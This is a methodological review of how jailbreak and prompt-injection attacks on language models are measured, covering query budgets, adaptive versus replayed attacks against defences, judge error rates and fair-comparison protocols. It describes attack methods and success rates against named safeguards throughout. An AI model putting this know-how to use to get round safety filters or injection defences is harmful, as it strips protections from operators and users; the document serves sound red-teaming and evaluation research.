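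*MultiBreak* (2026) compares ASR@1 for single prompts and conversations with the same harmful intents and finds that conversations succeed more often. It counts a whole conversation of up to six turns as one attempt, so an attempt can use up to six queries in a conversation but only one with a single prompt. An automated attack generated the single prompts separately, so the two sets may differ in writing quality as well as format.

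Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the success of conversational attacks comes from extra search. They ran five attacks on four models, first with each attack's original settings and up to 50 interactions with the target, then with at most ten interactions, three retries per turn and no restarts. Averaged over the four models, the success rate of ActorBreaker fell by 29 percentage points, X-Teaming by 23, Chain of Attack by 20 and Foot-In-The-Door by 4, while Crescendo's rose by 1. The ranking of the attacks also changed. Against GPT-5, Chain of Attack succeeded more often than Foot-In-The-Door under the higher limit (81% versus 71%) but less often under the lower one (46% versus 65%).

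Each attack's own judge produced these figures. The researchers cut total interactions, retries and restarts together, so the drop cannot be attributed to any one of them. Crescendo's rate on GPT-4o rose by 5 points with the smaller budget. A smaller budget cannot cause that on its own, so differences of this size may be chance or a side effect of other settings. The drops of 20 points or more are too large to dismiss that way. For three of the five attacks, much of the published success came from having more chances.

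Crescendo and X-Teaming write each message in light of the conversation so far, while the other three attacks plan their messages in advance. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Crescendo's message writer with those of other attacks and left the rest unchanged, its success rate fell substantially. They tentatively suggest that Crescendo and X-Teaming do better because they make more use of the target's replies.

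### Replayed and adaptive attacks

A replayed attack is written beforehand and sent unchanged. An adaptive attack is one the attacker revises in response to the model or defence under test. Nasr and colleagues argue that defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections look strong mainly because their developers test them with replayed attacks, or with standard automated attacks not adjusted to the defence.

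One study tested 12 published defences of four kinds: special prompts, extra training, filters that screen text, and hidden checks that a manipulated model is supposed to fail. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work. The evolutionary search had up to 800 queries per scenario. It also made attacker calls, which are calls to models that help the attacker. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new versions of the attack, and another model graded them. A reinforcement-learning attack, which trained the attacker model as it went, ran 32 sessions of five rounds for each goal, or 160 queries. The human attackers were over 500 participants in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. The researchers checked the successful automated attacks by hand.

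The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded against most of them more than 90% of the time. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the rate rose from a reported 2% to 96%. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, a defensive prompt, and 100% against Circuit Breakers, a training method. The main exception was PIGuard, a filter, where the rate was 71%.

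The most detailed results are for the evolutionary search on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for agents. "Replayed" is the success rate of one fixed injection template from AgentDojo. "Median" is the median number of queries to the first success, excluding scenarios where the search failed.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: replayed | Adaptive | Median | GPT-5 Mini: replayed | Adaptive | Median |
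|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 0% | 69% | 38 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 0% | 81% | 81 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 0% | 75% | 45 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 0% | 56% | 76 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 0% | 71% | 110 |

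The GPT-5 Mini columns give the strongest evidence against relying on replayed attacks. The fixed template never worked, with or without a defence, so a developer who tested only with that template could have concluded that any defence was perfect. The search succeeded in about half to four-fifths of the scenarios.

But the figures do not show how much of the increase came from adapting. One column records a single fixed template and the other a search of up to 800 tries, so the increase combines the effects of revising the attack and of trying more times. Cisco's comparison similarly combines the effects of conversation and extra queries. A fairer control would send 800 variants without using the replies. The best evidence for adaptation is a result on MELON, a defence that runs the agent a second time with a different task and checks whether it takes the same actions. With Llama-3.3 70B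 as the agent, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker model had no information about the defence and 95% when it had information about how the defence worked.

The headline figure of over 90% also depends on the model behind the defence. On GPT-5 Mini, none of the defended versions in the table reached that level. With Spotlighting, the search succeeded 28 percentage points less often on GPT-5 Mini than it did with no defence, although Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompt-based defences add no robustness to the undefended model. Over the roughly 80 scenarios they used, that gap is too large to attribute to chance.

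People and programs are even harder to compare on equal terms. In 29 scenarios that both attacked, the search succeeded in 69% within 800 queries, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. However, the human figure treats all participants as one attacker, which combines their tries. For example, 200 people with 50 tries each would have 10,000 in total. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

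### Whether such budgets are realistic

A defender can object that few real attackers work under these conditions. When the search attacked a filter, it received the filter's confidence score after every try, and the human contestants watched the agent's reasoning and actions live. Someone who plants text in a web page sees neither the score nor what the agent is doing. Very few criminals can recruit 500 people, and a company that suspends accounts for suspicious activity would not let one customer send 800 attacks.

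Nasr and colleagues answer that they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. Computer security usually assumes that the attacker knows the system and has plenty of computing power. By that standard, a defence isn't secure if a day of computation on a cluster of ordinary processors can break it. They leave attacks that take less effort to future work.

The reported query counts weaken the objection. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search needed between 13 and 46 queries, depending on the defence, which a script could send with little effort. An attacker with a copy of the defence could also run the search privately and send the target only the finished text, so no limit set by the target would restrict the search.

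The objection has some force for a service that monitors its users. With PIGuard in front of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 71% and the median number of queries rose from 13 to 46, so an attacker would be easier to detect. But the agent also completed 39% of its legitimate tasks, down from 74%, so few companies would accept that protection. A defender who considers 800 queries unrealistic can choose a smaller number and publish the success rate within it, but a claim of near-zero success isn't defensible unless it states the query budget.

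### A competition as a source of stored attacks

Participants in the public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues adapted their indirect prompt injections during the contest, and the organisers then kept a selection to replay. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use software tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen.

Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, but participants succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, or 35%. They made about 12,000 attempts, an average of around 325 per scenario. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, they succeeded at least once in all 37. Participants chose their own scenarios and learned from one another, so these per-scenario rates are not proper ASR@k figures, but they are closer than the per-attempt rate to what a persistent attacker would achieve.

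Dziemian and colleagues built the stored pool by sampling up to nine successful attacks for each pair of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They then sent each attack once to each of the 13 models in the competition and to two others. The attacks succeeded 53% of the time against Qwen3 VL 235B, 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% against Claude Opus 4.5.

Attacks transferred better from some models than from others. Of the 44 attacks in the pool that had worked on Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% worked on each of the other models. Of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, none worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues think that attacks that defeat strong safety training exploit weaknesses in how all these models follow instructions. Participants could also reuse what had worked on one model against another, which may have inflated the transfer rates.

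A replay score therefore depends heavily on which models supplied the stored attacks. Most came from the weaker models, which makes Opus 4.5 look more robust. The 2.5% attack success rate against it corresponds to about 67 successes. At least half of its own 44 attacks worked again when replayed, so roughly a third or more of those successes came from under 2% of the pool. A pool with more attacks of that quality would have given a much higher rate.

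The pool also makes models that were not in the competition look more robust, because no attacks were selected for having beaten them. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two added models, was beaten by 16% of the attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At most 369 of the stored attacks (nine for each of 41 scenarios) can have been selected for having beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all of those had worked again, removing them would leave its rate at about 36%, so this bias explains only part of the gap.

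Single replays are also noisy. Many attacks failed when the organisers replayed them against the same model they had originally succeeded against, and Dziemian and colleagues recommend testing each attack several times. The stored attacks are still a useful benchmark for later models, as long as readers treat the score as the success rate of one old collection, not of an attacker who can write new attacks.

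### Four hard cases

A ten-turn conversation is one attempt and ten queries. The attacker uses more queries if they delete a refusal, go back a turn and try other words, as many conversational attacks do. Ten turns with three retries each would allow 40 queries, and Zhang and colleagues capped total interactions as well as retries to prevent this. If a tester reports only "one conversation", readers can't tell that the attacker may have had 40 times the query budget of a single prompt.

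A batch of ten samples from one request is ten queries. It is also ten attempts if the attacker can read all ten responses and use whichever is harmful. If the application shows only one of the responses, the attacker has made one attempt. A limit on requests counts the batch as one in either case, so a developer who relies on such a limit needs to state how many responses each request can return.

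In the competition, the choice of unit changes the success rate by a factor of about four. Participants could try an attack and see the response before deciding whether to submit it to the judges. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of the 271,588 tries but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. Dziemian and colleagues divided by tries and removed identical texts sent to the same model in the same scenario. Sending the same text ten times therefore counts as one attempt by their method, but as ten by the method Hughes and colleagues used when they sent unchanged requests repeatedly.

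An attack developed on one model and sent once to another counts as one attempt and one query on the new target. Reporting the result as ASR@1 is correct, but it is a poor estimate of how often a beginner's first try would succeed. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on other models at least 44% of the time when sent once, while tries in the competition succeeded, on average, at most 8.5% of the time on any model. Participants had made about 200 tries against Opus 4.5 for each success. A fair report would list the single query to the new target and, separately, the roughly 200 tries per success on the original model.

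The last case is a universal prompt, one text that works for many goals. If the search for it costs S queries and each use costs q, an attacker with G goals spends

S/G + q

queries per goal. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, by Nasr and colleagues' count, makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps to produce one short string, or 256,000 in total. (They are cheaper than ordinary queries, since the attack reads off probabilities and doesn't need a full response.) Spread over a thousand goals, with one use each, that is 257 queries per goal. Over ten goals it is 25,601. A tester could therefore make the same attack look a hundred times cheaper simply by adding goals to the list.

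Publishing S and q separately avoids this and lets readers calculate how many queries an attacker needs for one goal or for thousands. Sometimes nobody can measure S. In the competition, one participant found a template that, with small changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The participant's earlier failed attempts contributed to all of those successes, and there is no natural way to divide them among the scenarios. After such a template is published, S is zero for anyone else who uses it.

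Testing one universal prompt on a thousand goals gives a precise success rate for that prompt, but only one observation of the search that produced it. A second search might find a much better prompt or none at all. Calculating a confidence interval for the attack method therefore requires repeating the search.

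## What counts as a success and how judging errors grow with the budget

A tester can count every query correctly and still publish a wrong success rate, because the judge, whether a person or a program, may misclassify responses. Researchers often use a program as the judge without defining what it should look for. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or left the definition to the judge.

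Common judges define success differently. Keyword matching counts any response without a refusal phrase as a success. The HarmBench classifier, a model trained to label responses, checks for a clear instance of the requested behaviour, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 checks for unsafe text. An obvious joke in response to a request for fake news would count as a success under keyword matching, but not under a judge that requires plausible harm.

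Wan and colleagues gave eight judges the same 1,040 responses from Greedy Coordinate Gradient attacks on two small Llama models. One of the researchers labelled all the responses by hand and found success rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. The judges' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and two judges ranked the models in opposite orders. The HarmBench classifier gave rates of 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, largely because it missed 14 successful requests for misinformation on Llama 3. OpenAI's moderation tool gave rates of 3.5% for Llama 2 and 7.7% for Llama 3, mainly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The difference between the two models was statistically significant with the moderation tool but could be chance with the classifier.

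The success rate also depends on the cutoff score. With one judge's scores from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% when a 3 or higher counted as a success and 1.3% when only a 5 did.

### Judging errors at one attempt

Let α be the true share of responses that are successes. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of real successes it recognises. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures it wrongly calls successes. Recognised successes make up TPR × α of all responses, and wrongly flagged failures make up FPR × (1 − α), so at one attempt

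measured ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues show how a judge can make two equally vulnerable systems look different. In their example, half of the responses from each system are real successes, and the judge is right about 80% of responses from each. Yet the measured success rate is 46% for system A and 60% for system B. These figures imply that the judge correctly labels 76% of successes on A and wrongly flags 16% of failures, while on B it correctly labels 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures.

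This can happen with real models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that Claude 2.1 had a distinctive safe behaviour which two judges often mistook for harm, a mistake they rarely made with other models. A single accuracy figure would hide the problem, so they recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each model and attack. With the TPR and FPR known, a tester can solve the equation for the true rate:

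α = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

### How false positives accumulate

When an attacker needs only one success in k attempts, a single mistake by the judge can count a goal as reached. If the model never gives a harmful response and the judge wrongly flags each response with probability f, independently of the others, the share of goals counted as reached is 1 − (1 − f)^k.

| Attempts per goal | f = 0.1% | f = 1% | f = 5% |
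|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 15 | 1.5% | 14% | 54% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

If a judge mislabels 1% of failed attempts as successes, a model that was never broken will have a measured ASR of 14% at 15 attempts and 63% at 100. To keep this false ASR below 1% at 10,000 attempts, the judge could make only about one such mistake per million responses.

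If each attempt really succeeds with probability p, the judge flags it with probability TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p), and that probability replaces p in the formula for repeated attempts. A constant false-positive rate gives every goal a minimum apparent chance of success. In Halder and colleagues' analysis, such a minimum produces exponential growth, so a noisy judge can make a model's protection seem to collapse under repeated attempts when it doesn't.

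Independent errors at the same rate on every goal are close to the worst case. If the judge is always wrong about 1% of goals and never about the rest, the false share stays at 1% however many attempts the attacker makes. Real judges probably fall between these cases, since a model's refusals and a judge's mistakes both tend to repeat across attempts.

In an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, judges disagreed more as the budget grew. The researchers sent 50 harmful requests in plain wording to Llama 2. With one response per request, the ASR was 0% under all three judges. With 100 responses per request, it was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under a fine-tuned classifier, and 50% under a language model with detailed scoring instructions. An informal check by hand found at least one real success for about 42% of the requests. Repeated sampling therefore exposed a real weakness, but more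 than half of the successes under keyword matching were apparently false. Some responses were incoherent text containing words from the request.

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) report the largest check on this effect in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They ran five attacks on four open models, used one automated judge to pick out apparent successes, and had people label 6,642 of them. For Best-of-N, a single flagged response was weak evidence that the attack had worked. On the small model Gemma-3-1B, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks compared. It had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision on that attack, which is the share of flagged responses that are real successes.

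That correction may underestimate Best-of-N's success rate, because it treats each goal as if it had only one flagged response. If 30% of flagged responses are real successes and the errors are independent, a goal with five flagged responses has an 83% chance of containing at least one real success. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged responses per goal instead of stopping at the first. Combining several judges did not help, because they often agreed on the wrong verdict.

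Their headline claim, that judges do little better than a coin flip, needs qualifying because they tested four further judges on a balanced set of harmful and harmless responses that the first judge had already flagged. This sample leaves out nearly all the plain refusals, which are the easiest responses to judge and the most common in a long attack.

### Checking apparent successes by hand

If people check every flagged response, the only false positives that still accumulate are those the checkers also get wrong. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful automated attacks this way. But the work grows with the budget. With 159 goals, 10,000 attempts at each and a false-positive rate of 1%, the checkers would have to reject about 15,900 responses.

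The attack also has to continue after a flagged response is rejected. Suppose each attempt on a goal has a 0.5% chance of real success, and the judge recognises every success but wrongly flags 1% of failures. The first flagged response is a real success only about a third of the time. A tester who stops at the first flag and discards false flags would report an ASR of about 33% at any large budget. An attacker who kept trying would succeed on over 99% of such goals within 1,000 attempts.

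Checking flagged responses does nothing about missed successes. If the judge misses them at random, the measured rate after hand-checking becomes

1 − (1 − TPR × p)^k

A judge that detects half of the successes makes the attacker appear to need about twice as many attempts. The gap between the measured and true success rates often closes at large budgets, because the judge has to detect only one success for a goal that has many. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the judge's true positive rate is 50%, the measured rate is 5% instead of 10% after one attempt, but over 99% after 100.

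Some of a judge's misses are systematic, and more attempts don't reveal them. OpenAI's moderation tool has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses in Wan and colleagues' test were responses to misinformation requests. For a goal in a category the judge doesn't cover, the number of recorded successes can stay at zero however often the attack succeeds. The tester can find these misses only by having people read a sample of the responses that the judge did not flag.

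### How accurate automated judges are

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges on 596 responses from the HarmBench validation set, each labelled by three people. One judge was the HarmBench classifier, and the other three were general chat models that Gao prompted to judge whether each response complied with the harmful request. The last two columns of the table follow from Gao's figures, which imply that the human labellers, by majority vote, found about 270 responses (45%) harmful.

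| Judge | Precision | Recall (TPR) | FPR | ASR it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 0.9% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 0.6% | 3% |

The same responses could thus support a claim of 53% or 3%. Gao also added harmless text around the harmful content, such as an opening sentence of refusal. At least one of these additions changed the verdict on 57% to 100% of the successes that the chat models had recognised, depending on the model, but on only 3.4% of those the classifier had recognised. When Gao optimised a short suffix using the classifier's weights, the classifier changed its verdict on 21 of 30 responses.

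The chat models were small and ran in compressed form, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so these results are weak evidence about stronger judges. *Style Over Substance* (2026) reports much smaller effects. In its tests, changes of tone alone reversed 2.1% of correct verdicts by GPT-4o-mini, 1.7% by Llama Guard 4 and at most 0.6% by the other language models.

Gao recommends that researchers report the judge's precision and recall on a human-labelled sample of the same data, publish the ASR multiplied by precision beside the raw ASR, test the judge with at least one attack that leaves the harm intact, and prefer a dedicated classifier. The first recommendation is the most useful because error rates from one set of responses may not apply to another. The HarmBench classifier recognised 97% of successes in Gao's data but only 56% (27 of 48) in Wan and colleagues' data. Its false-positive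 rate in the latter was about 0.6%, far below Gao's 16%, but that would still produce a false ASR of about 45% at 100 attempts if the errors were independent.

Multiplying by precision is a weaker remedy. As Gao acknowledges, it doesn't restore missed successes. Precision also depends on how common real successes are. With the classifier's TPR and FPR from the table, a model with a true rate of 5% would have a measured rate of 20%, and the classifier's precision would be only about 0.24. Multiplying by the precision of 0.835 would therefore give 17%, more than three times the true rate. The equation for α gives the right answer, but it needs the FPR, which *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports alongside precision and recall. Neither correction works directly on ASR@k, because both deal with single responses. Correcting ASR@k requires the errors per goal at the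 full budget, which means checking the whole procedure against human labels.

Judging errors can be large even in an established benchmark. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses a group of judges that together miss 16.4% of hazardous responses and flag 37.9% of safe ones. If those rates applied to every response, the judges would flag 38% of responses from a perfectly safe model and 84% from a completely unsafe one. The benchmark grades systems against a fixed reference to cancel part of the error. Its documentation warns against treating the absolute rates as precise and acknowledges that the error may not cancel evenly, because it can vary with the system and the attack.

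### Succeeding once and succeeding reliably

ASR@k counts an attack as successful if at least one of k attempts succeeds. A stricter measure requires the same prompt to work every time. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k succeed is p^k. At p = 0.5 and k = 10, at least one success is almost certain, but the chance that all ten succeed is about one in a thousand.

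The stricter measure can also reverse a ranking. In the earlier example, model Y (p = 0.02 on every goal) was far more vulnerable over 100 attempts than model X (p = 0.5 on a tenth of the goals). If the attack has to succeed on both of two tries, X is more vulnerable, with a rate of 2.5% compared with 0.04% for Y.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at Qualcomm, propose a measure of this kind in *The Great Pretender*. Their Consistency for Attack Success (CAS) is 1 for a prompt if the judge returns a verdict of "harmful" in all k evaluations, and 0 otherwise. Averaging CAS over prompts gives an ASR that cannot rise as k grows. They tested Best-of-N, Crescendo, and two methods in which a second model refines the attack, PAIR and TAP. The targets were five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the judges were two sizes of Llama Guard 3.

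The abstract reports that attack success rates fall by up to 30 percentage points when a prompt has to succeed more than once. In the main comparison, going from one evaluation to ten lowered success rates by 12 to 24 points. PAIR, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. The attacks' ranking stayed the same.

However, the loss seems to have come from the judge rather than the prompts. When the researchers set the judge's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero, the success rate did not fall between one evaluation and ten. If each evaluation had used a new response from the target, some responses would probably have been harmless, and the rate would have fallen even with a perfectly consistent judge. The unchanged rate suggests that the judge was evaluating the same response each time. Hughes and colleagues found better evidence that prompts are unreliable, since successful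 texts worked again only 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Requiring unanimous verdicts also overcorrects. A judge that recognises a harmful response 95% of the time, with independent errors, will do so ten times in a row only 60% of the time. Setting the judge's temperature to zero removes the disagreement, but the judge can still repeat the same error. The size of the loss is uncertain because the paper describes its evaluation set as ten prompts in one place and 1,000 in another. With ten prompts and five runs of each, a measured rate of 80% would have a 95% interval of roughly 67% to 89%.

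Monteuuis and colleagues recovered much of the loss by accepting a prompt during the search only if it passed ten times in a row. This raised the success rate at ten evaluations by 12 to 30 points compared with accepting a prompt after one pass. But such a search needs at least ten queries for every prompt it accepts, so it isn't comparable with an ordinary search at the same number of prompts.

### Which measure suits which harm

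Some harms take only one successful attack. An agent that makes one unauthorised transfer has already done the damage, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that with harassment the text itself may be the harm. ASR@k is the right measure for these cases, with k set to the number of tries a real attacker would get.

Other harms require a long series of correct answers, and the attacker's chance of success then depends heavily on whether they can recognise a correct one. Suppose a project needs 20 answers and the model gets each right with probability 0.5. An attacker who can't tell which answers are right has about a one in a million chance of getting all 20 right. An attacker who can check each answer and ask for it up to ten times has a 98% chance. Someone writing malicious software can often test the code, so ASR@k for each step is still informative. But the reliability of a single answer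 matters more for someone following a laboratory procedure, who may discover an error only after weeks of work.

Even carefully checked success rates may overstate how often attackers get usable help with these harms. Schwinn and colleagues' annotators counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, whether or not its instructions would work. Wan and colleagues used a similar rule for weapons and hacking. Such labels only measure whether the safeguards failed.

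A third approach requires one attack to work on many requests. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas of misuse, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. In their July 2026 tests for the research organisation FAR.AI, 63 of 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks met this standard on Grok 4.5, and none did on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with no universal jailbreak may still have answered some requests, so the result is better evidence about sustained misuse than about a single leaked answer.

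## Comparing attacks at an equal budget

In a position paper at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference, Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. Both rates must estimate the same kind of quantity (conceptual coherence), and each must estimate its quantity accurately (measurement validity). A judge that never made a mistake would, on its own, meet only the second condition.

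To define an attack success rate, a tester has to specify what counts as a success, which population of goals the result should apply to, and what knowledge and budget the attacker has. The tester also has to decide how to combine several tries at one goal into a single verdict. If any of these choices differ between two attacks, their success rates estimate different quantities. A significance test can't fix that because it accounts only for chance variation. A definition can also be precise but irrelevant. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a tester could define misbehaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus", which has nothing to do with safety.

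### The best of 392 responses against a single one

The comparison of Generation Exploitation (89%) with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (31%) fails the first condition. Generation Exploitation keeps the request unchanged and varies the model's text-generation settings. It generated 392 responses per goal, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model chose the most promising one for the judge. Greedy Coordinate Gradient had one response per goal.

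Counting an attack as successful if any of 392 responses succeeds is an easy standard to meet. If all goals were equally hard, a 0.56% chance of success per response would be enough for an 89% success rate.

Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison, in which the judge would also evaluate responses to 392 of the 500 attack texts that Greedy Coordinate Gradient produces on its way to the final one. Both rates would then be the best of 392, though the two attacks would still use very different amounts of computation.

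They also tested whether the settings themselves mattered, using 100 harmful requests from the original study and 49 responses per request under each setting. The success rate of a single response stayed near 20% under nearly all settings, while the best-of-49 rate rose as the settings became more random. Extra randomness made many requests less likely to succeed but raised the chances of others from practically zero to slightly above it, and those small chances added up over 49 tries. Most settings therefore make little difference to an attacker with one try, although the original study had concluded that some make a model more vulnerable.

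### Plain resampling as a baseline

A new attack has to beat simply repeating the original request, since repetition alone can produce a high success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a large study of 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, in which each jailbreak got about 50 tries per goal but the "no attack" baseline was computed from one response. When they sampled 50 responses to each of the study's 160 unmodified requests from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the success rate was 83%. The best jailbreak in the study had scored 88% on that model, and most of the others had scored below 60%.

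This result damages the case for the weaker jailbreaks, but 83% overstates how easily a model gives dangerous help. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 2.0, which makes responses very random, and their judge was not identical to the original study's. Many of the requests were barely harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy. The original study had already reported a 31% success rate for a single response to the plain wording. On the more serious HarmBench requests, Hughes and colleagues reached only about 7% on Gemini 1.5 Pro after repeating the same prompt 500 times.

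The figure applies only to the model and requests tested, but the same baseline can be used for others. Anyone who scores an attack by its best result in k tries can also report the best result from sending the original request k times unchanged. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest Best-of-N as a harder baseline because it changes the wording on each try.

### A shared limit on target calls

Query limits were routine in older research on images altered to make a classifier mislabel them. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, included the number of queries in their definition of the attacker, partly because commercial image services charge for queries. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2020) allowed up to 10,000 queries per image and reported the mean and median number of queries alongside success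 rates. An attack succeeded if the label changed while the pixels stayed within a fixed distance of the original, so these researchers, unlike people who test language models, didn't need a fallible judge.

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, propose a protocol of this kind for jailbreaks that need only query access. It works as follows:

1. The tester fixes the goals, the target model with its settings, and the judge, and uses them for every attack.
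2. Each attack gets at most B target calls per goal.
3. Every response from the target counts as one call, including refusals, blocked responses and responses the attack uses only to warm up. Ten responses returned in one batch count as ten.
4. The attack stops at the first response that the judge accepts, or after B calls.
5. The tester reports ASR@b for every b from 1 to B, which gives the success-budget curve.
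6. The tester also reports the average number of target calls, and counts attacker calls separately.

A goal on which the attack fails counts as B calls in the average, which makes the average a summary of the curve:

average target calls = Σ (1 − ASR@b), summed over b = 0, 1, …, B − 1, with ASR@0 = 0

Each term is the share of goals still unbroken after b calls, each of which needs another call. An attack can't improve this number by giving up on hard goals, as it could with a median over successes only.

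Readers can also use the formula to check reported averages. An attack with a 3% success rate at 100 calls must average at least 97 calls. He and colleagues' main results pass this check, but a few entries in their supplementary tables fail it, including one that lists a 3% success rate with an average of 61.4 calls.

### Eleven attacks under one limit

He and colleagues ran 11 attacks with B = 100. Three were sets of hand-written templates, one was Best-of-N, and seven used the small open model Qwen2.5-7B as the attacker. The targets were two sizes of Llama 3.1, two sizes of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, and GPT-4o. The judge was Llama Guard 4.

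With five calls against Llama-3.1-8B, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of 200 HarmBench goals and Best-of-N on 43.5%. With 100 calls, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%. TAP's lead at five calls is far too large to be chance. Best-of-N's nine-goal lead at 100 calls could be chance on its own, but Best-of-N also finished ahead on this model in the paper's other tests.

The next table gives average rates over the five targets on 100 goals from JailbreakBench, another public collection of harmful requests. It leaves out the templates, which run out after five or eight calls.

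| Attack | 1 call | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 92.4% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 59.6% | 68.8% | 78.6% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% | 24.4% | 33.4% | 55.0% | 65.4% | 77.2% |
| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 59.6% | 65.4% | 71.6% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 6.8% | 26.6% | 34.4% | 44.6% | 54.4% | 60.6% |
| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 36.8% | 43.0% | 47.8% | 54.4% |
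| AutoDAN | 2.0% | 10.0% | 14.0% | 33.8% | 38.0% | 44.2% |
| GPTFuzzer | 5.6% | 17.4% | 23.6% | 30.2% | 33.2% | 39.8% |

PAIR ranks last at one call, third at five and sixth at 100, while ReNeLLM ranks first at every budget. Averages also hide large differences between targets. On HarmBench at 100 calls, TAP beat Best-of-N on GPT-4o (85.0% to 54.5%) but lost to it on the larger gpt-oss model (22.5% to 71.0%).

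He and colleagues conclude that simple attacks remain competitive when all attacks get equal access. CodeAttack, a set of eight fixed templates, averaged 90.7% on HarmBench, more than any attack except ReNeLLM. That result may understate how well the templates work, because the researchers tried each one only once. They set the target's temperature to zero, so resending a template would have produced much the same response. Under ordinary settings, an attacker could resend it and might get a different response.

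The conclusion is less secure for Best-of-N. The protocol stops at the first response the judge accepts, so false positives accumulate with the budget, and Schwinn and colleagues found many of them when they had humans check Best-of-N's results. When He and colleagues switched to GPT-4o as a stricter judge and allowed 20 calls, Best-of-N reached 7% on GPT-5, 2% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 50%, 12% and 43% for TAP. The budget and the targets changed along with the judge, so Best-of-N's low rates can't be attributed to the judge alone. But TAP's results on the smaller gpt-oss suggest that the judge matters. TAP achieved 60% of the JailbreakBench goals in 20 calls with GPT-4o as the judge and 56% in 100 calls with Llama Guard 4. More calls can't lower a success rate, so the difference must come from the judge or from chance variation between runs.

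The paper's error bars understate the chance variation between runs. The intervals come from resampling the goals 2,000 times, which He and colleagues acknowledge doesn't capture how results would vary if they ran the attacks again. Their tables appear to include an accidental rerun. Best-of-N uses no attacker model, so changing the attacker model should not have affected its results, yet its HarmBench rate on the smaller gpt-oss is 92.0% in one table and 85.5% in the other. Rainbow Teaming scored 0% on the larger gpt-oss with HarmBench goals and 47% with JailbreakBench goals, a gap that probably comes from a failed run rather than the difference in goals.

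### What the attacker spends elsewhere

Counting only target calls leaves out most of the calls ReNeLLM makes, because it rewrites a request repeatedly before sending anything to the target. To succeed on 60% of the JailbreakBench goals on Llama-3.1-8B, ReNeLLM needed a limit of one target call but averaged 17.5 attacker calls per goal. PAIR needed 13 target calls but only 7.1 attacker calls. At a success rate of 90%, ReNeLLM needed four target calls and 30.3 attacker calls, while Rainbow Teaming needed 82 target calls and 20.0 attacker calls.

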